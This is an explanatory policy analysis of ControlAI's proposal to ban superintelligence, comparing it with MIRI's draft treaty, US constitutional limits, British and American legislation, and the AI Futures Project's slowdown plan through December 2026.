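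ControlAI's other reply is that the prohibitions apply to models of any size. This closes the gap in the law, but a regulator would still have to find out that a small developer had broken a prohibition. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper suggests regulating the developer's conduct as a whole and not only the properties of its models. Its examples include how a company handles new algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders. Rules like these could cover a large company's algorithmic discoveries before they went into any model, but they would be less useful against a small developer that nobody had heard of.

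### MIRI's stricter draft

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty that deals with better algorithms more directly. The table compares its thresholds with those of Phase 0 and Aguirre, as Koopmanschap and Barten give them.

| | Phase 0 | Aguirre | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs a licence or monitoring above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Training is illegal above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
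| Hardware needs a licence or monitoring above | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s | 16 H100s |
| Hardware is illegal above | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s | no figure |

MIRI's draft would ban training at a thousandth of Phase 0's limit. The two documents are thirteen months apart, but progress at Ho's rate over that time would justify lowering the limit only about sevenfold. The rest of the difference is a disagreement about how much risk to accept. MIRI's draft would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of GPT-4, although people could keep using AI that already exists. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, so that developers could not use it to get round the ban. Chips would have to move into monitored facilities, and inspectors who could not verify what the chips were doing could have them switched off.

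The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. This matters because a computing threshold loses force as algorithms improve. Phase 0 stops AI systems from improving other AI systems but leaves human researchers free to do so, and its thresholds would keep losing force as those researchers found better algorithms. MIRI's approach is more complete but also much more intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten list monitoring researchers' employment among its measures, and Phase 0 has no comparable measure.

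### The regulator and its powers

Each country would build a regulator from its AI safety institute. A safety board within the regulator would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model or an application. A scientific advisory group would keep the board informed about new capabilities.

The regulator's independence would take different forms in different countries. In Britain, the AI Security Institute would remain under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart would leave the Department of Commerce and become an agency like the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. ControlAI doesn't explain who would prevail if these commissioners disagreed with the expert board that sets the thresholds.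 The proposal would also let Congress leave the American institute where it is or move it to another department, but advises against the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which face legal restrictions on dealing with American companies. Real independence may not be possible in a one-party state such as China.

Fees from the companies it regulates could fund the American regulator, as they partly fund the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI expects this to speed up decisions. It might also make it harder for the agency to refuse the largest training runs, because the companies applying to do them would pay the most in fees.

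A reader of the plan's announcement pointed out that a company ordered to shut down a system might hesitate to use its "kill switch", because doing so would be costly. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly, but then thought that A Narrow Path already intended something similar, with companies holding the switch only until suitable chips were widespread. Miotti described such chips in his interview. They could check that a training run had permission and that the developer's licence was still valid, and could record how much computing power the run used. In October 2024 they were still prototypes.

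Of the briefs, only the general one lists penalties for breaking a prohibition. The regulator could revoke a developer's licences, prosecute it and delete its AI systems. "A Narrow Path" goes further by letting the regulator have whole teams fired and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The regulator would need to choose the bidders carefully, since a rival that bought the chips could carry on with the same work. The American and British briefs include the power to order shutdowns but not prosecution or deletion, so a legislator working only from them would have to devise the penalties.

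### Limits under the US Constitution

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that licensing frontier models in the United States would almost certainly require new legislation, which means a president could not set up this system alone. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which plainly includes the AI industry, but other parts of the Constitution restrict how it does so.

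Staggered terms will not make the agency's commissioners independent if a president can fire them at will. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and presidents have long disputed Congress's right to protect commissioners from dismissal. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court let the president remove members of two independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court.

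The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is a greater obstacle to restricting research than to licensing data centres. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and academics sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully made people ask permission to publish it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should also consider what the code does when it runs.

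A training licence mostly concerns what a computer does. It applies to anyone who performs 10^25 operations, whatever ideas they hold, so the government would have a reasonable chance of defending it in court. A ban on research like MIRI's is much harder to defend if it stops scientists from publishing or discussing their ideas. The government briefly won such a case in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

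The penalties raise questions under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without due process, or for public use without compensation. A company that had to delete a model worth billions of dollars would demand a hearing, and probably payment. But in an emergency, courts let officials act first and hold the hearing later, and they have often refused compensation when the government destroyed property to prevent a public danger. A shutdown order would be easier to defend than permanent deletion, because a company that won its case could switch the model back on.

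Due process also requires a criminal law to state clearly what it forbids. A limit of 10^25 FLOP easily meets this standard, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. A ban on AI that surpasses "human intelligence in general tasks" might be too vague, in which case a judge could dismiss the charge without deciding whether the system was superintelligent.

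## From plan to campaign, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 ControlAI began lobbying for Phase 0's measures through a campaign called the Direct Institutional Plan. Campaigners write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then brief everyone involved in democratic decisions, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask each person to take a public position. ControlAI encourages people in any country to do this independently.

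The campaign asks governments for Phase 0's main measures: bans on superintelligence, automated AI research and dangerous abilities such as hacking, along with safety cases and licences. But it omits the twenty-year term and seeks to ban only the "deliberate" development of superintelligence. Developers cannot foresee what a model will be able to do, so a company could still build superintelligence unintentionally.

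ControlAI tried the method in Britain first. In under three months, more than 20 parliamentarians, over a third of those it had briefed, gave public support. Miotti reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the work also led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices.

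*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares the British campaign with eight others. Both writers support the campaign, and they disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. About three staff had collected 125 signatures in sixteen months, roughly twice the yearly rate of Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. The comparison also shows that the signatures had not led to a law by May 2026, whereas Friends of the Earth won a binding climate law three and a half years after launching its campaign. Between October 2024 and December 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

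### The 2025 sprint and the problem of China

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, joined ControlAI in inviting people to look for faults in "A Narrow Path". Longterm Wiki summarises a project by Giftson, who concluded that states need more incentive to sign the plan's treaty, that the licensing system is inequitable, and that the plan does not prepare for extreme, unforeseen events. A reviewer agreed that Phase 0 lacked incentives to join.

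The criticism is fair, because a country that stays out benefits from everyone else's restraint and can keep building. Phase 0's national laws therefore need a treaty, or something close to one, to bring in all the major powers.

Another participant examined how such a treaty would work in China and thought the plan relied on four doubtful assumptions, including that regulators would be independent of politicians. In 2020 the Chinese authorities halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin. The participant cited this as a sign that Chinese regulators may not act independently when national priorities are at stake. The case also shows that the Chinese state can stop a very large company almost overnight, so the main difficulty is who decides when to use that power.

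The participant proposed giving up on independence and aiming for competence and outside verification, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work alongside agencies within Party-led ministries. This arrangement is a useful model for declared data centres. But China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil sites to offer for inspection, and a ban on superintelligence would have to cover military and undeclared sites too.

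Phase 0 also assumes that local officials will carry out national policy. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province could similarly shield an AI company that brought growth and prestige. The participant suggested strong central supervision, and international training and equipment programmes that would give outsiders a tactful way to observe local officials.

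The third assumption was that laboratories would comply. The retailer Pinduoduo had put malware in its shopping apps that used flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. The participant blamed this partly on weak oversight inside the company. An AI laboratory might train several models below the licence threshold on smuggled chips, pass an audit and then merge them into a much more capable one. That could happen in any country, though the participant expected weaker legal liability to make it more likely in China. The proposed remedies were security features in chips, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and help from the Party committees that already exist inside technology companies.

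Finally, the plan assumes that governments that sign will keep wanting to comply. China depends on foreign technology for the best chips, so it would lose a lot by leaving a treaty, but it will have less to lose as it learns to make its own. The United States is already in the stronger position, and the participant thought it might be the greater obstacle to an agreement. "A Narrow Path" doesn't deal with states that break their commitments until Phase 1, but the participant wanted incentives from the start. States that stayed out would face sanctions, while members would get advanced chips with built-in controls, senior roles in joint projects and a share of the profits from safe AI.

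These incentives partly conflict. Denying China chips gives it more reason to make its own, which would end the leverage. Supplying chips gives members more of the computing power that Phase 0 is meant to limit.

A treaty may need to offer fewer rewards if governments believe superintelligence is dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considers two countries racing to build it. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds it first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if both go slowly. A country whose rival is racing should race too. But if the rival goes slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may outweigh the advantage of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it expects the other to.

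On his numbers, holding back can be the better choice even for a government that is very hostile to its rival. Suppose a government scores extinction as 0 and survival under its own leadership as 1, so racing alone is worth 0.5, and that if both sides hold back, the result is worth the midpoint between its own leadership and its rival's. Holding back is then better as long as the government scores a world led by its rival above about 0.11. But a government that thought racing no more dangerous than going slowly would race whatever its rival did.

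ControlAI's briefings try to change what officials believe about the risk, so they could also affect whether countries would join a treaty. But the Direct Institutional Plan works through elections, legislatures and a free press, and ControlAI has no equivalent method for persuading the leaders of China. The briefings it reports took place in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany.

### What the supporters signed

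In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Cheat Sheet*, a campaigner's handout from April 2026, gives the total as more than 136,000 signatures. The signers endorsed Phase 0's aim but not its licences or its twenty-year term. Their condition for lifting the prohibition is closer to MIRI's preference for a halt until humanity is ready.

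The 125 British lawmakers endorsed a weaker statement, which doesn't mention a ban. According to lgonza, 93 of them sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The statement says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks Britain to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Fortune that success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She also wanted formal recognition of the threat, with guardrails.

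In June 2026 Miotti wrote of more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who wanted binding limits, "up to a ban". That is accurate, but "up to" includes weaker limits, so it would be wrong to count all of them as supporters of prohibition.

A smaller British group has gone further. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two Houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also asked him to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The government refused to back the bill, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Out-Law's *Lawmakers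 seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

ControlAI drafted the bill, and its published version, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, improves some of Phase 0's wording. It defines superintelligence by whether a system could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. A court could apply that test more easily than a comparison with human intelligence "in general tasks", though it would probably have to rely on experts' predictions. The draft allows life sentences for individuals. It punishes recklessness as well as intent, so a company could not escape punishment by saying it had created superintelligence by accident.

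The rule on AI research is also narrower than Phase 0's. AI could still help to build other AI if a person approved the aims, designs and methods before each important stage, so most of the coding help that laboratories now get from their models might remain legal. Data-centre operators would have to record and report who uses their computing power, but would not need a licence. The ban has no expiry date.

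### Banning superintelligence but not data centres

In April 2026 ControlAI published *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* by Connor Leahy, its American director, and Gabriel Alfour. They argue that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system nobody can control would threaten the country that built it. But they oppose a domestic ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament", arguing that the United States would lose economic and military strength while its companies built abroad or invested in better algorithms. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. They would restrict computing power and other ingredients of superintelligence through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

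This is consistent with Phase 0 on superintelligence itself. Miotti made the same case in June in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), urging the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work for a treaty. In September he still argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments "need to act now".

ControlAI has changed its position on computing power, or at least its timing. The leading American companies already use data centres far above Phase 0's limit. If the United States enacted that limit alone, the companies would have to close or shrink those data centres, a much bigger sacrifice than not building new ones. Leahy and Alfour could accept the limit only as part of an international agreement. Licences fit their argument more easily, because a country can require permission to run a data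 centre without giving up the data centre.

Miotti had always said that all the major powers would have to adopt Phase 0, so the condition is not entirely new. But it makes the strictest limits on computing depend on other governments, including China's. Leahy and Alfour don't say how many countries would be enough. In his June essay, Miotti warned that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make superintelligence so cheap to build that monitoring would fail. If he is right, a limit that takes effect only after a long negotiation may come too late to work.

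The British draft fits poorly with the April argument. It would ban automated AI research three months after becoming law, without waiting for other countries, and would not punish work done wholly abroad. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could move the banned research to California, just as Leahy and Alfour expect American companies to move their data centres. The draft does require ministers to seek a treaty, including measures to induce other countries to join.

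For countries that refuse, Miotti suggests export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. Leahy and Alfour add that states have a right to defend themselves against a country pursuing superintelligence. These proposals answer the complaint from the sprint mainly with threats. Miotti also points out that people once doubted that nuclear non-proliferation could work, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty took effect. Nuclear deterrence survived those failures, but a single superintelligence might be enough to cause the catastrophe Miotti fears.

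### What existed by December 2026

No American state requires a licence to train a frontier model. As The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027 New York will require similar frameworks and reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws could give a future licensing authority useful information, but companies still decide whether to train a model.

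The federal bill from Sanders and Casar comes much closer to Phase 0. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Sanders was also the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building data centres, as Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) note in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*. ControlAI shares his main aim of banning superintelligence but opposes the data centre moratorium.

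Burnham has taken up the lawmakers' idea of using the G20, but not their proposed ban. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. ControlAI wants the opposite order for superintelligence, with national bans leading to a treaty.

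In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company can end the delay at any time. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

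### The AI Futures Project's slowdown

The strongest rival to Phase 0 is the plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios reports that Kokotajlo, Larsen and their co-authors want to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly, and would disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their safety work.

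A twenty-year prohibition starting at the end of 2026 would last until 2046, only six years longer than the AI Futures Project's plan. Both plans need rival powers to verify what happens in each other's data centres. The main disagreement is that the AI Futures Project would let developers approach superintelligence gradually in the meantime.

This gives prospective members more reason to join the slowdown, since they would keep getting more powerful AI. It may also help safety research. Carlsmith warns that a regime that simply shuts down AI development can obstruct the alignment research it is meant to allow time for. If researchers can learn to control very capable systems only by studying systems nearly as capable, they could spend much of Phase 0's twenty years without the evidence they need.

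However, if companies publish their training methods, a country or company outside the agreement can copy them and will need less computing power to catch up. Gradual progress also shortens the time a member would need to build superintelligence after leaving the agreement. A government that abandoned the slowdown in 2038 would already have systems close to superintelligence, while one that abandoned Phase 0 that year would have much more work left.
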